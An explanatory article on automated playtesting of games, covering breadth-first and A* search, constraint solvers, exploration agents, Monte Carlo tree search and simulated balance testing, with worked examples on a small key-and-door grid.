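# Automated playtesting and the use of AI to judge AI-made work

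## What does it mean for a program to playtest a game?

Automated playtesting means using computer programs to try out a game, or part of one, and find out how it behaves. Developers use it on hand-designed games, but much of the research concerns material made by another program, called a generator. Researchers call this way of making material procedural content generation. *Search-Based Procedural Content Generation* (Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues, 2011) defines content as everything that affects play except the game engine and the behaviour of computer-controlled characters. This includes levels, maps, quests, dialogue, weapons and even the rules. An early example of procedural generation is the space-trading game *Elite* (1984), which fitted hundreds of star systems into a few tens of kilobytes by storing each planet as a handful of numbers and working out the rest when the player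 needed it.

People tested games before programs did, and they still do. Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Towards LLM-Based Automatic Playtest*, use "playtest" to mean people playing a game in order to test it. The tester opens the current version and plays in real time, relying only on what the screen shows, as *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026) points out. One session can reveal a door that will not open, a jump that is too hard and a stretch that is dull. It can also take an afternoon, and game generators work faster than that.

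King's puzzle game *Candy Crush Saga* had more than 18,700 levels by May 2025, according to *Candy Crush is using AI to help solve puzzles* (Parvini, 2025). The blog post *Playtesting Candycrush* (2022) quotes King's researchers as saying that human playtesting took seven days for each batch of 15 new levels. At that rate, a single team would need about 24 years to test the whole game. The researchers trained a neural network to play instead, and could then estimate a new level's difficulty in under a minute. The number of levels to test is also growing. Todd Green, who manages the franchise, told Parvini that his designers rework several hundred levels a week and could potentially get through thousands with AI drafting the changes.

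AI can now help make whole games quickly too. Roblox, a platform on which users build and play each other's games, disclosed in October 2026 that more than 80% of its 100 most-played games had used AI to speed up their creation, and that a game made almost entirely with AI had reached its top ten (Takahashi, 2026, *Roblox says more than 80% of its top 100 games used AI*). *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a browser shooter whose first version the model Claude Fable 5.2 produced from one prompt in about eight hours, without human feedback. *On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems* (Withington, Cook and Tokarchuk, 2024) notes that a level generator can often produce billions of distinct levels, so a person could look at only a minute fraction of them. Of the 86 generators it surveys, only 27 had been evaluated with human players.

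### One small level and three questions

What would a tester want to know about a generated level? The example below is a six-by-six grid. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and cannot enter a wall.

```
S . . # . E
. # . # . .
. # . D . .
. # . # . .
. # . # . .
. . K # . .
```

S is the start, K a key, D a locked door, E the exit and # a wall. The door is the only gap in the wall that divides the grid in two, and it opens only for a player carrying the key. The shortest solution takes 15 moves: seven to the key, four to the door and four to the exit. *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* (Khalifa, Gallotta and colleagues, 2025), a set of twelve test problems for generators, includes a similar one in which the generator must produce a maze with a key, a door and some enemies.

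A player can complete the level exactly when at least one sequence of legal moves leads from the start to the exit. Any such sequence is called a witness, because showing it proves that the level can be completed. The 15 moves are a witness. Moving the key to any free square to the right of the wall makes the level impossible to complete, even though it still has one key, one door and one exit, and looks no worse. *Deep Learning for Procedural Content Generation* (Liu, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2020) uses a level of this kind to explain why games are harder to generate than pictures. A generated image of a car with mismatched wheels still shows a car, but a level whose last door has no matching key is essentially worthless until somebody repairs it. On a grid this small, a program can use exhaustive search, which tries everything, to determine whether a level can be completed.

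Before a program can test whether a game is fair, someone has to define fairness. Suppose a second player starts in the bottom-left corner and races the original player for the single key. The second player needs two moves to reach it and the original player needs seven, which is clearly unfair. But if a guard patrols the short route, the danger may cancel the head start, depending on how well the two players handle guards, so a program can't judge fairness from the grid alone. A designer might decide that "players of equal skill should win equally often", and a program could then estimate whether they do, but only for the players it simulates. In a single-player game, fairness has more to do with whether the difficulty is proportionate. Togelius and colleagues hold that content the player must get through is unacceptable if its difficulty is wildly out of proportion to the rest of the game.

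No feature of the grid determines whether a level is fun, and no choice of definition seems to help much. A 15-move walk along corridors might delight a child who has just learned what keys do and bore an adult who has played such games for a week, and neither would be wrong. Asked how King knows whether a level is fun, Green said that it is "different for different people". *PlayCraft* (2026) draws on the game designer Raph Koster's theory that people enjoy games because they learn and come to master the patterns in them. If he is right, the same person can enjoy a level on Monday and not on Friday. Togelius and colleagues concluded in 2011 that any estimate of how much a piece of content adds to fun was bound to rest on conflicting assumptions.

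The first question is about the level itself, the second is about the level together with its players, and the third is about something that exists only in how people react. Showing that a tester is wrong therefore takes different evidence for each. A single completed playthrough disproves a program's claim that a level is impossible, but only people's own responses can disprove its claim that the level is delightful.

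### What the program measures

Nobody can compute fun directly, so researchers compute a proxy measure, something they hope goes along with fun, such as how close the finish was or how long a solution takes. They also use proxies for some questions that have exact answers, because the exact check may be slow or awkward to write. *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (2026) describes a generator of levels for *Lode Runner*, a 1983 game about collecting gold. The researchers measured playability as the share of gold pieces that a simple program could reach by exploring outwards from the player's position. To keep the check quick, they left out the player's ability to dig, the movement of enemies and the order in which the player collects the gold. Only 22.67% of the original game's own levels pass, so the measure can reject playable levels. It can also pass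 levels that trap the player, because it ignores deadlocks. The researchers acknowledged these limits and called the result "perceived playability".

A program can get its evidence in several ways. It can read features directly from the level, such as the number of keys, without playing it. It can send an artificial player through the level and record what happens, which is playtesting in the literal sense. Or it can collect data from people as they play, such as when they quit. Reading features takes little compute, and it was the most common approach in the survey by Withington and colleagues, with 37 uses. But a program that only counted keys, doors and exits would not catch the level with the misplaced key.

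Luo and colleagues stress that a tester must both reach the relevant behaviour and recognise when it is wrong, and that a skilled player can miss a defect. Suppose a bug lets anyone through the door in the example. An artificial player built to win would skip the key, reach the exit in nine moves and report a success. To catch the fault, the test needs something that flags going through the door without the key as wrong. Software engineers call anything that does this a test oracle. For the door, the oracle can be a line of code that reports a fault if the player stands on D without the key.

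Nobody can write a line of code that checks whether "the door looks locked" or "the level rewards attention". Developers increasingly use a judge for this, a model that takes in evidence about the game (screenshots, a record of the moves, perhaps the code) and returns a verdict or a score. They often give it a rubric, a written list of criteria to mark one by one: the door stays shut without the key, the screen shows when the player is carrying the key, the exit ends the level. The judge may be the same model that played the game, as with the language-model agents that now test games by clicking and pressing keys, or a separate model that is given only the recording. The difference between playing and judging matters when a verdict is wrong, because the tester may never have reached the fault, or the evidence may have shown it and the judge passed it anyway.

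### The loop, and three jobs for a tester

Testing is usually one step in a loop. A generator produces a candidate, a tester examines it and gives a score or verdict, and a person or program then keeps the candidate, discards it, or changes it and tries again. *The Quest for Content* (Zamorano, Cetina and Sarro, 2023), a review of 118 articles on search-based generators, describes evaluation similarly, as the step that determines whether to use the content, discard it or recombine its parts into something new. The test must be stricter for content that players can't avoid. *Borderlands* players routinely drop useless randomly generated guns and pick up others, but players can't skip a dungeon that blocks the only road.

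The simplest use of a tester in this loop is as a filter, which accepts or rejects each candidate without changing the generator. In the example, a filter would discard every grid for which it found no witness. This is safe within limits, but wasteful when good candidates are rare.

A score also lets the generator build its next candidates from the best of the last ones. This requires the tester to give partial credit. Khalifa and colleagues illustrate this with a maze that should take at least 20 steps to solve, where the score depends on how close the solution comes to that length. If the score rose in simple proportion, the example level would get 0.75, and a longer detour to the key would raise it. Their experiments suggest how much this guidance helps. One program drew 100 new candidates at random in each of 200 rounds and kept the best 100 it had seen. It ended with at least one valid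 piece of content in 32 of 360 runs. An evolution strategy, which makes new candidates by altering good old ones, did so in 191 runs, and a genetic algorithm, which also combines pairs of them, did so in 224. On the maze with the key and the door, the random program's best score rose by less than 1% over the whole run.

The drawback is that a score pushes the generator towards whatever the score measures, including its mistakes. The *Lode Runner* generator was rewarded when the simplified program could reach gold it could not reach before. That program cannot dig, so the generator gets no credit for gold that a player could reach only by digging. Khalifa and colleagues similarly caution that a generator that does well on their own *Super Mario Bros.* problem, where a standard path-finding program stands in for the human player, is good for one hypothetical player.

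The remaining job is that of final examiner, who judges whether the finished work is good. The tester that supplied the score can't do this reliably, because the generator has spent the whole process raising that score and would be expected to earn a high mark whether or not the work improved. Luo and colleagues therefore ask whether an improvement survives situations withheld during the process, independent checks in the game engine, and review by people. At King, bots play a new level thousands of times before release and report on its difficulty, among many other things. Designers then decide whether the level gives the experience they intended, as the company's Sahar Asadi explains in mobilegamer.biz's *How King balances human and AI-powered design in Candy Crush Saga*.

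Automated playtesting has begun to interest people outside games because developers now use AI models to grade essays, advice, research summaries and other work that AI models wrote. A grader may overlook the same faults that the writer tends to make. An essay grader's opinion can often be checked only against another opinion, but a game has rules that a computer can execute. If a judge approves a level where the key is locked behind the door it opens, anyone can run the level and find that the player can't get out.

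Luo and colleagues report one such comparison from the SWE-Game benchmark, using human-labelled behaviours from 100 games that AI agents had built. Checks that executed the game reached a balanced accuracy of 92.59%, while a model that judged from video reached 78.41%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on sound and faulty cases, so a judge that approved everything would get 50%. This gap would have been much harder to see without the means to run the games. A model that used a rubric to score how the games looked did rather well. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.829 with people's ratings of 200 clips, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. However, people rated recordings of play, so it remains unclear what they would have thought if they had played the games themselves.

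## Can a program establish that a generated level can be completed?

A program can determine with certainty whether the small level with the key and the door can be completed. It first needs a description of each situation the player can be in, called a state. Here a state consists of the player's square and whether the player holds the key, because nothing else that changes affects what the player can do next. The level has 36 squares, and the player either has the key or doesn't, so there are at most 72 states. The player can reach only 40 of them, because nine squares are walls and the player can't get past the dividing wall without the key.

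### Searching every state

Breadth-first search visits these states in order of how many moves they take to reach. The program keeps a queue that at first holds only the start. It repeatedly removes the state at the front, tries each of the four moves from it, and adds any new states to the back. In the example, the search spreads down the left-hand column and along the top row, and both branches reach the key after seven moves. Squares the search has already visited then count as new states, because the player now has the key. One branch goes through the door on move 11 and reaches the exit on move 15. The program has recorded which state led to each new one, so it can trace the route backwards and print it as a witness. No route is shorter, because the search would have found a shorter one earlier.

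If the key is to the right of the wall instead, the search visits the 14 free squares on the left, finds no new states and stops with an empty queue. This result is also a proof. The level cannot be completed, because every state the player could reach has been in the queue and none of them had the player at the exit.

A* (pronounced "A star") is designed to reach the exit after examining fewer states. For each state, it adds the number of moves made so far, g, to an estimate of the moves still needed, h, and it continues from the state with the lowest g + h. For a player without the key, a sensible estimate is the distance to the key, plus the distance from the key to the door, plus the distance from the door to the exit, ignoring walls. At the start this gives 0 + (7 + 4 + 4) = 15. A player who takes the key and then turns left along the bottom row has made eight moves and is at least nine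 from the exit, which makes 17, so the search does not continue along that branch. If the program breaks ties in favour of the state reached in more moves, it examines only the 15 states on one shortest route before reaching the exit. Breadth-first search has found 36 states by the time it has looked 14 moves ahead.

As long as the estimate never exceeds the true number of moves, the first route that A* completes is a shortest one. A poor estimate slows the search. For example, an estimate that only counted squares to the exit would first send the search along the top row and into the wall. If no route exists, A* must still explore every reachable state to prove it, so the estimate saves little or no time.

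### When the search has to stop early

Suppose the designer adds ten identical crates that the player can push. A state must now include the position of every crate. On an open six-by-six grid, the player can be on any of 36 squares, with or without the key, and there are 183,579,396 ways to place ten crates on the other 35 squares, for a total of at most about 1.3 × 10^10 states. The walls in the example reduce this to roughly 290 million, which a program could still search given enough time, but a slightly larger grid would bring the number back up. Searching that many states for each of thousands of levels would take too long, so an automated tester stops after a fixed number of states.

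Some shortcuts reduce a program's search without causing it to miss a solution. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (Baghal, 2026) describes two for Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The first treats all the squares the player can currently walk to as one state, because walking changes nothing until the player pushes a box. The second works backwards from the targets to find squares from which no box can ever reach one, and never considers pushing a box there. These shortcuts don't make the problem easy in general, because the shortest solution can be exponentially long in the size of the puzzle, and so may be too long to write out.

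A program also cannot establish that a level can be completed by checking how closely it resembles existing levels. Baghal trained a model to fill in hidden squares of Sokoban puzzles, without telling it which puzzles were solvable, and then used it to generate 50,000 new ones. The small-scale tile patterns in the new puzzles resembled those in the training puzzles almost exactly as closely as the patterns in real puzzles kept out of training did. Yet only 77.4% of the new puzzles were solvable, and removing a single wall made 94.5% of the others solvable.

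A sequence of moves that completes a level proves that the level can be completed, however the program found it. A search that reaches its limit without finding one doesn't settle the question, because a solution may lie beyond the limit. This happens even with good games. In *PuzzleJAX*, Earle, Todd and colleagues (2025) ran breadth-first search on a small set of puzzle games made by people, with a limit of one million states, and it completely solved only half of them. One of the games it struggled with was *Notsnake*, in which every step flips the colour of a square. The researchers recorded four successful human plays of that game, averaging 95 moves.

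For some games, no limit on the search would be high enough to settle every level. Demaine, Hall and colleagues (2024) proved in *You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels* that, for generalised versions of several *Super Mario* games, no program can decide in every case whether a level is completable. A program that tries longer and longer playthroughs will eventually complete any level that can be completed, but it may run for ever on one that can't. The proof needs arbitrarily many enemies in one place and a timer that is enormous or absent, so it doesn't cover a real console with finite memory. A real console has a finite number of states, though there can still be far too many to search.

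A careful tester therefore needs a third verdict, "undecided". A filter that treats undecided levels as impossible protects players from broken levels but discards some good difficult ones. It also favours generators whose levels happen to be easy for the search to solve.

### Stating the rules and letting a solver build the level

So far the program has received a finished level and tested it. Answer set programming instead makes the test part of the generator. The designer writes down what a level may contain and what must be true of it, and a general-purpose solver returns only levels that satisfy the description. Smith and Mateas (2011), in *Answer Set Programming for Procedural Content Generation*, explain the three kinds of rule this takes. For the key-and-door level they might run as follows:

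- Choice rules cover what might be true. Each square is a wall or floor, and exactly one square holds the start, one the key, one the door and one the exit.
- Deductive rules cover what follows. If the player can be on a square after some number of moves, the player can be on any open neighbouring square one move later, and the door counts as open only to a player with the key.
- Integrity constraints rule things out. No level is allowed in which the player never reaches the exit.

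Smith and Mateas's example is a six-by-six grid of coloured tiles, on which the player may step only between colours that are the same or adjacent on a colour wheel. Five lines of code generated coloured grids, many of them impossible to complete. Adding a constraint and a few rules to define winning removed the impossible grids, and another constraint removed those that a player could finish in fewer than 22 moves.

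There are about 10^28 ways to colour such a grid, too many for the solver to list and test, so it builds a level one piece at a time. If the walls placed so far already surround the start, it rules out every level containing those walls without filling in the rest. Many solvers also record why an attempt failed, as an extra constraint that prevents another failure for the same reason. Smith and Mateas do not promise that this is always faster than generating whole levels and testing them. However, every level the solver returns is guaranteed to fit the designer's description, and if the solver proves that no level fits, the designer learns that the requirements contradict one another.

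The solver can return each level with a playthrough that proves the level can be completed. *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus* (2025) used a constraint-based generator called Sturgeon in this way to build a large collection of levels. Sturgeon also produced levels that were certain to be impossible, by requiring that the player cannot get from the start to the goal. Such a collection is useful for checking other testers, because it is already known whether each level can be completed.

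The guarantee covers only what the designer can express in logic. The structures must be finite, so in practice the designer has to set a maximum size and a maximum number of moves. Smith and Mateas say the method can't handle fun or beauty. For difficulty, they suggest a partial substitute: collecting recognisable ways in which a maze is too easy and forbidding each of them.

### Requiring every solution to use the intended idea

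A completable level can still fail to work as intended. If the wall at the top of the example's dividing column is removed, the 15-move witness still works, so a filter that checks only for a witness passes the level. But the player can now ignore the key and walk along the top row to the exit in five moves.

*Quantifying over Play*, by Smith, Butler and Popović, describes this problem in *Refraction*, a puzzle game that teaches fractions. Players split and combine laser beams to supply targets with the right amount of power. One designer built a level for practising 1/12 + 1/12, and included two sources of 1/6 to catch players who thought that 1/6 + 1/6 made 2/12. Much later, the team noticed that a single 1/6 source supplied the 2/12 required, so a player could finish the level without adding anything.

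What the team wanted was a puzzle p with a solution s such that, for every attempt t,

Solves(s, p) and [if Solves(t, p), then Concept(t, p)].

The first part requires one working solution. The second requires every solution to use the concept the designer has in mind, such as splitting a beam and recombining it. A single solution that avoids the concept is enough to fail a level, so only a complete search can show that the level passes. In the key-and-door level, this search takes little computation. The program deletes the key and searches again. It visits the 14 squares on the left and stops without finding a solution, which proves that every solution uses the key. With the gap in the top row, the same search finds a way out without the key.

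*Refraction* has far too many arrangements of pieces to check them all, so Smith and colleagues combined two solvers. One generates a puzzle with a solution, and the other searches for a way to solve the same puzzle without the required concept. If it finds one, that shortcut becomes a new constraint on the first solver, which rules out other puzzles that would fail for the same reason. The researchers rejected a simple pipeline, in which one program generates solvable puzzles and another discards those with shortcuts, because the first program would get no feedback from the second and could keep generating variations of the same flawed puzzle.

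On a laptop from about 2011, the system took 7.26 seconds to produce a puzzle that nobody could solve without at least one splitter and one combiner. Requiring two of each took 18.9 seconds. The hardest example took 152 seconds. It had three pairs of sources and targets, and every solution had to join all the pieces into a single network. Earlier tools could not accept such requirements directly. The proof covers only the pieces on the board, so a player might still place the right splitter by luck without understanding the fraction.

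*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), named after the commercial puzzle game *The Witness*, generates grid puzzles in which an AI agent must discover a hidden rule by drawing paths. The program lists every path from start to goal that doesn't cross itself, then checks which ones the rule allows. It keeps a level only if removing the rule would allow more paths, since otherwise the rule makes no difference. This requirement is weaker than the one in *Refraction*, because a player might still draw a valid path without working out the rule. *Witness* therefore also rejects levels that simple strategies solve without using the rule, and levels where random play succeeds too often, a probability it can compute exactly. The automatic filters removed 97% of candidate levels, leaving 760.

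### When a language model writes the rules as well

In all these cases, a person has set, or at least approved, the game's rules. In *ScriptDoctor*, Earle, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) had language models write whole puzzle games, including the rules, and used search to test them. The games are written in PuzzleScript, a small language in which short rules describe how neighbouring objects affect each other. For instance, a rule can make a crate move when the player walks into it. Every PuzzleScript game runs on the same engine and takes the same few inputs, so one search program can play them all.

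The language model writes a game and the engine tries to compile it, that is, to turn the text into something playable. If that works, breadth-first search plays each level until it finds a solution or has explored one million states. The model then receives any error messages, together with the length of each solution and the number of states the search needed, and revises the game. It has ten attempts. A game succeeds if it compiles and every level has a solution of more than ten moves. The researchers tried OpenAI's GPT-4o with and without human-made games as examples, and with and without an instruction to reason step by step, in 20 trials each:

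| Prompt | Compiled | At least one level solved | Every level solved, in more than 10 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning only | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Examples only | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| Examples and reasoning | 80% | 55% | 5% |

With 20 trials, 5% is one game. In a separate comparison, the reasoning model o3-mini did best, with 93% of games compiling and 20% meeting the full standard. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The gap between the columns is more informative, because a game can compile and still be impossible to finish.

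The last column can also undercount or overcount successes. Some levels counted as failures may have had solutions, because the search limit is the same one that left half the human-made games in *PuzzleJAX* not fully solved. The ten-move minimum also excludes good short puzzles, as Earle and colleagues point out. A long solution doesn't make a puzzle interesting, though a minimum length is easy to set, and Khalifa and colleagues also require at least ten moves in their Sokoban problem. When the solver reported that solutions were too short, the model often just lengthened the level by a few rows or scattered some obstacles.

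More seriously, a game can be solvable because it is broken. In one of the generated games, the player controls a wizard and a rogue at the same time, and the wizard can teleport through some walls and destroy others. The search destroyed walls to shift the rogue into position, so that one last move put both characters on their targets. The researchers observed that the most complex games tended to be solvable despite faulty rules, or even because of them. Breadth-first search tries any move the engine allows and has no information about what a rule was supposed to do, so it cannot distinguish a bug that opens a way to the exit from an intended mechanism.

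### Exploring games that are too large to search

In a three-dimensional game, the player can stand at any of countless positions, facing any direction and moving at any speed. A program can't list all these states, but it can try to visit as much of the world as possible. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues took this approach at the games company Electronic Arts (*Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2021). They used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding some of its actions, and rewarded the program for going somewhere new.

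Their test map measured 500 by 500 metres, with climbable walls, lifts and sequences of jumps. The program kept a list of visited points at least five metres apart and counted the visits, N, to each. An agent arriving near a point received

R = 0.5 × (1 − N/500).

The reward therefore fell from almost 0.5 on the first visit to zero on the five-hundredth. As familiar places yielded less reward, the agents had to learn the jumps and climbs that led elsewhere. After each minute of play, they restarted at a point they had already reached, usually one with few visits. The 320 agents, running at once, covered about 90% of the map in 24 hours. Agents that moved at random but restarted in the same way reached only the easily accessible areas.

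Gordillo and colleagues detected faults by letting designers draw a boundary around the playable area and recording any route that crossed it. This exposed a section of wall from which the researchers had deliberately removed the collision box, the invisible shape that makes an object solid. It also exposed an unplanned fault, a gap between two objects where the physics engine trapped agents and then threw them into the sky. The program also counted how many agents were at each point when their minute ran out, since an unusually high count suggested that players could get stuck there. This method found all the traps the researchers had set, plus one they had made by accident.

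Here too, an agent's success proves more than its failure. The researchers marked two regions that players were not supposed to be able to enter. The agents got into one, and the recorded route proved that it could be entered. They never entered the other, which is reassuring, but a better climber might still get in. A map of visited positions can also omit information that a state would include. In the key-and-door level, an explorer rewarded only for new positions earns nothing extra for returning to the start with the key.

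Newer work varies what the explorers look for. *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025) used several cooperating agents, which covered more of a 3D game than a single agent by three measures, and in less time. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) looks for exploits in the ice hockey game *NHL26*. An exploit there may be a tactic that scores nearly every time without involving any strange location, so the method trains agents to score in as many different ways as possible.

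Researchers have paid less attention to how faults are recognised. Politowski, Guéhéneuc and Petrillo (2022), in *Towards Automated Video Game Testing*, reviewed research on game testing and complained that many studies had no test oracle, or relied on people to look for faults after the agents had finished playing. Wuji, an earlier system, used automatic checks as its oracle. According to Luo and colleagues, its developers studied 1,349 real bugs and derived four checks from them. With these checks, agents that balanced progress with exploration found three new bugs in two commercial games, and the games' developers confirmed them.

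### When the program tests a simplified game

Each proof in this section applies only to the version of the game that the program examined. *ScriptDoctor* runs the real PuzzleScript engine, so a player can enter any solution it finds. Constraint solvers usually work from a separately written description of the game, which leaves things out. *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2020) describes a method that needs the player's movement represented as a finite network of places and connections. *Guided Game Level Repair via Explainable AI* (2024) generated levels for *Super Cat Tales*, a platform game with wall jumps and ledge jumps, using a simplified version of the game's movement.

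If the simplified game allows a move that the real one forbids, the solver may return a solution that doesn't work. A program can easily catch this error by replaying the moves in the real game. Ning and colleagues replay every stored solution in the finished version of their puzzles for this reason.

An omitted move is harder to detect. The *Lode Runner* checker that could not dig rejected most of the original game's levels, and no replay would have revealed the mistake, since a rejected level has no solution to replay. Omissions matter most for claims about every way of playing. A solver may prove that nobody can reach the exit without the key, but the proof fails if real players can jump over the corner of a wall and the solver leaves out that jump. Gordillo and colleagues avoided navigation meshes, the simplified maps that guide many computer-controlled characters, because human players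 often move more freely than the mesh allows and find bugs outside it. In their map, the slope of one corner let agents climb a platform meant to be reachable only by lift.

Even a witness that works in the real game may be too difficult for people to carry out. A program can press a button at exactly the right instant as often as it needs to, so it can complete a platform level that requires 20 perfectly timed jumps in a row, which most players will never finish.

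## Can simulated matches show that a game is fair?

A search can prove that a level is completable without modelling how well anyone plays. A test of fairness also needs simulated players, since the usual aim in a competitive game is that equally skilled players win equally often, whichever side they take. Designers mostly call this balance. *Combining Procedural Content Generation and Heuristic Simulations for Automated Game Balancing* (Rupp, 2025) uses "balance" for equal chances built into the game and "fairness" for whether players feel they earned the result. Simulated matches can measure balance, but not fairness in this sense.

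Designers want more than equal chances of winning. Suppose both players choose from the same five weapons, and one weapon beats the other four. Neither player has an advantage, but four of the weapons are useless. The game-design course *Level 12.0* warns that even a perfectly symmetric game can have a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does. *Balancing Zero-Sum Games with One Variable per Strategy* adjusts a game mathematically until players have a reason to use every strategy.

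Changing the simulated players can completely change whether a game looks fair. In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If both move at random, the starting player wins 49.4% of the time, so the game looks almost perfectly fair. But a starting player who takes one counter and then always leaves a multiple of three wins every game.

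### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move

A tester therefore needs an artificial player that can play reasonably well, even if the designer changed the rules an hour ago and nobody knows a good strategy yet. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, is the standard choice because it needs only the rules. It judges a move by finishing the game from there many times and counting the wins. Each of these trial games is called a playout, and it has four steps:

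1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves it has already tried, choosing at each position the one with the highest score (explained below).
2. When it reaches a position with an untried move, it adds that move to its tree.
3. It finishes the game with random moves.
4. It records the result at every position along the way, as a win for one player and a loss for the other.

When its time runs out, the program plays the move with the best record. The score in step 1 is

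w/n + c × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of playouts that have used the move, w is how many of them the player making the move won, and N is the number of playouts that have passed through the position. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves that the program has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how much this matters.

Suppose the program has run 100 playouts of the counters game. It began 80 of them by taking one counter and won 44, or 55%. It began the other 20 by taking two and won nine, or 45%. With c = 1, taking one scores 0.79 and taking two scores 0.93. Taking two scores higher despite its lower win rate because the program has tried it less often, so the next playout starts with that move. In purely random playouts, the difference between the moves is small, with taking one winning 53% and taking two winning 46%. But as the tree grows,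 the program finds good replies for both players, so the win rate for taking one rises towards 100% and the rate for taking two falls towards zero.

To test balance, the program plays both sides in many matches and counts how often each side wins. Jaffe (2013), in *Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods*, notes that designers can easily adjust the program's strength, because each extra playout makes it play slightly better. He proposed matching it to a chosen person by varying its computing time until the two performed equally well. This would copy the person's strength but not their style, which would require a program built to play like people.

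### How many matches are enough?

Suppose one side wins 55 of 100 simulated matches. The standard error of a win rate p over n matches is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is about 5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from about 45% to 65%, so the game could be perfectly balanced or that side could win nearly two matches in three.

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of matches, so halving it takes four times as many. An error of 5 points either way requires about 385 matches, and an error of 2 points requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02², or about 2,400. Running these is quick if a match takes a fraction of a second, but slow if a language model has to reason about every turn, and slower still if an optimiser is comparing hundreds of versions of the game.

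An optimiser usually tests each version of a game in only a few matches and keeps the one that scores best, which may have been lucky. The chosen version therefore needs to be tested again in new matches.

More matches reduce sampling error, but they don't make the simulated players any better. A million random games would only confirm that the counters game is fair to random players, with a win rate of 49.4%. Simulated players can also be too skilled. In a game with no chance or hidden information, two perfect players get the same result every time, so a designer can't use their win rate to predict how often ordinary players would win.

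Many games cannot be equally balanced at every skill level. Jaffe's example is the fighting game *Street Fighter*, where some characters' special attacks need complicated sequences of button presses, while others mainly need the player to hold a direction and wait. Beginners tend to do better with the simpler characters, which are then at a disadvantage in expert play. A designer has to decide which skill level to balance the game for, and a tester has to simulate players at that level.

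### Taking a move away

A win rate between two sides can show that something is wrong without showing what. Jaffe, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play*, proposed a more specific test, which forbids one player from using some part of the game and measures how often that player still wins. The opponent is unrestricted, knows about the restriction and exploits it. A tie counts as half a win.

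When the players are otherwise equal, the forbidden move hardly matters if the restricted player still wins about half the matches, and it is essential if that player almost never wins. In the counters game, a skilled starting player normally wins every time, but one who may never take two counters loses every time to a good opponent. The same method can test for dominance. If a player who must always use one strategy still wins half the matches against an opponent who knows this, that strategy may make the others pointless.

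Jaffe explains why counting how often players use each move is misleading, though simpler than restricting what players can do. Chess players move their knights much more often than their kings, yet chess would be a very different game if the king couldn't move. An artificial player may also happen to prefer one of several equally good strategies, which would skew the counts. Restrictions can also measure less concrete things. Limiting a player to looking one move ahead shows how much planning matters, and making it ignore the opponent for the first few rounds shows how much adapting matters.

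The team tried the method on *Monsters Divided*, a card game that teaches fractions. Both players reveal a monster card at the same time. Each card is red, green or blue and shows a fraction. The colours determine whether the higher fraction wins, the lower one, or the one closer to a half. Players can also use power cards to change a fraction. The game was small enough for the team to compute perfect strategies with no sampling error.

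In one version, with a power card that added 1/2, a player who never used green still won 13.54% of the time against a perfect opponent, compared with 7.44% for a player who never used blue and 7.83% for one who never used red. The team concluded that green was too weak, since it could not beat red even with the extra 1/2. In another version, a player who couldn't use a card to multiply their own fraction by 2/3 still won 47.41% of the time, so using the card that way made almost no difference. After about twenty versions, the researchers had a set of cards that seemed good enough to test with people.

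Testing still required human players, because a restriction on play may hurt a perfect player much more or less than an ordinary one. The designer must also decide what a good result would be, since in some games every piece should be essential, while in others players should be able to ignore weapons they dislike.

### Comparing the cost of different choices

The same concern arises in games without opponents. *The Sims Mobile* lets players guide characters through everyday life, including careers and relationships, with no set goal. If one relationship takes far more work than another, players who choose the harder one are worse off. *Exploring Gameplay With AI Agents* (de Mesentier Silva, Borovikov and colleagues, 2018) describes tests of this, run before the game's release and based on questions from its designers.

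The researchers first tried to control the real game, but the agent had to wait for animations and menus, so they rebuilt the relevant rules as a separate program that carried out actions about a thousand times faster. The agent chose each action with A* search, examining up to 2,000 possible states.

One question was whether friendship, romance and rivalry took similar effort. Each had five events to complete in order. Over 1,000 runs, the friendship and rivalry events took an average of three or four appointments each, but the second romance event took 13. The designers found in the game's settings that this event required about twice as much experience as the second friendship or rivalry event. They changed it in later versions.

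The agent also behaved oddly in one event of the barista career, where it did a few actions, collected the smallest reward and let the time run out. Reaching the next stage took more than twice the effort and gave the same reward. The designers traced this to a mistake in the settings and fixed it. The culinary, fashion and medical careers needed different numbers of actions to reach level 10, but the team decided that this matched its intentions and left it unchanged.

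This is good evidence that simulation can find imbalances worth fixing. The agent didn't need to play like a person, because the designers could check each discovery directly in the settings. Human players may need a different number of appointments, since they don't search 2,000 states before choosing an action.

### Balancing generated levels

Rupp built the balance test into a level generator. In his game, *Feast & Forage*, two players on a six-by-six grid compete to collect five pieces of food or outlive each other. Water and rocks block the way, and eaten food has a 2.5% chance of growing back each turn.

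One program generates a playable level. A second, trained by reinforcement learning, then swaps pairs of tiles to even the players' chances of winning. After each swap, two artificial players that follow fixed rules play 14 matches. The balancing program earns a reward if the win rate moves closer to 50% and a penalty if it moves away. Because the reward depends only on wins, the method can transfer to other games without new measures for food, health or distance.

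Rupp chose 14 matches by testing 500 levels and adding two matches at a time until the win rate rarely changed by more than 5 points. The estimate is steady by then, but it can still be wrong. If the players split 14 matches evenly, the 95% interval for one player's win rate runs from about 27% to 73%. If draws are ignored, a level on which one player really wins 60% of the time would produce a 7–7 split in about 16% of tests, compared with 21% for a perfectly balanced level.

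Human playtesters compared levels before and after balancing without knowing which was which, and in most cases they perceived the balanced version as more even. Their judgment matters because the artificial players always follow the same rules, and Rupp acknowledges that the estimated balance depends entirely on those rules.

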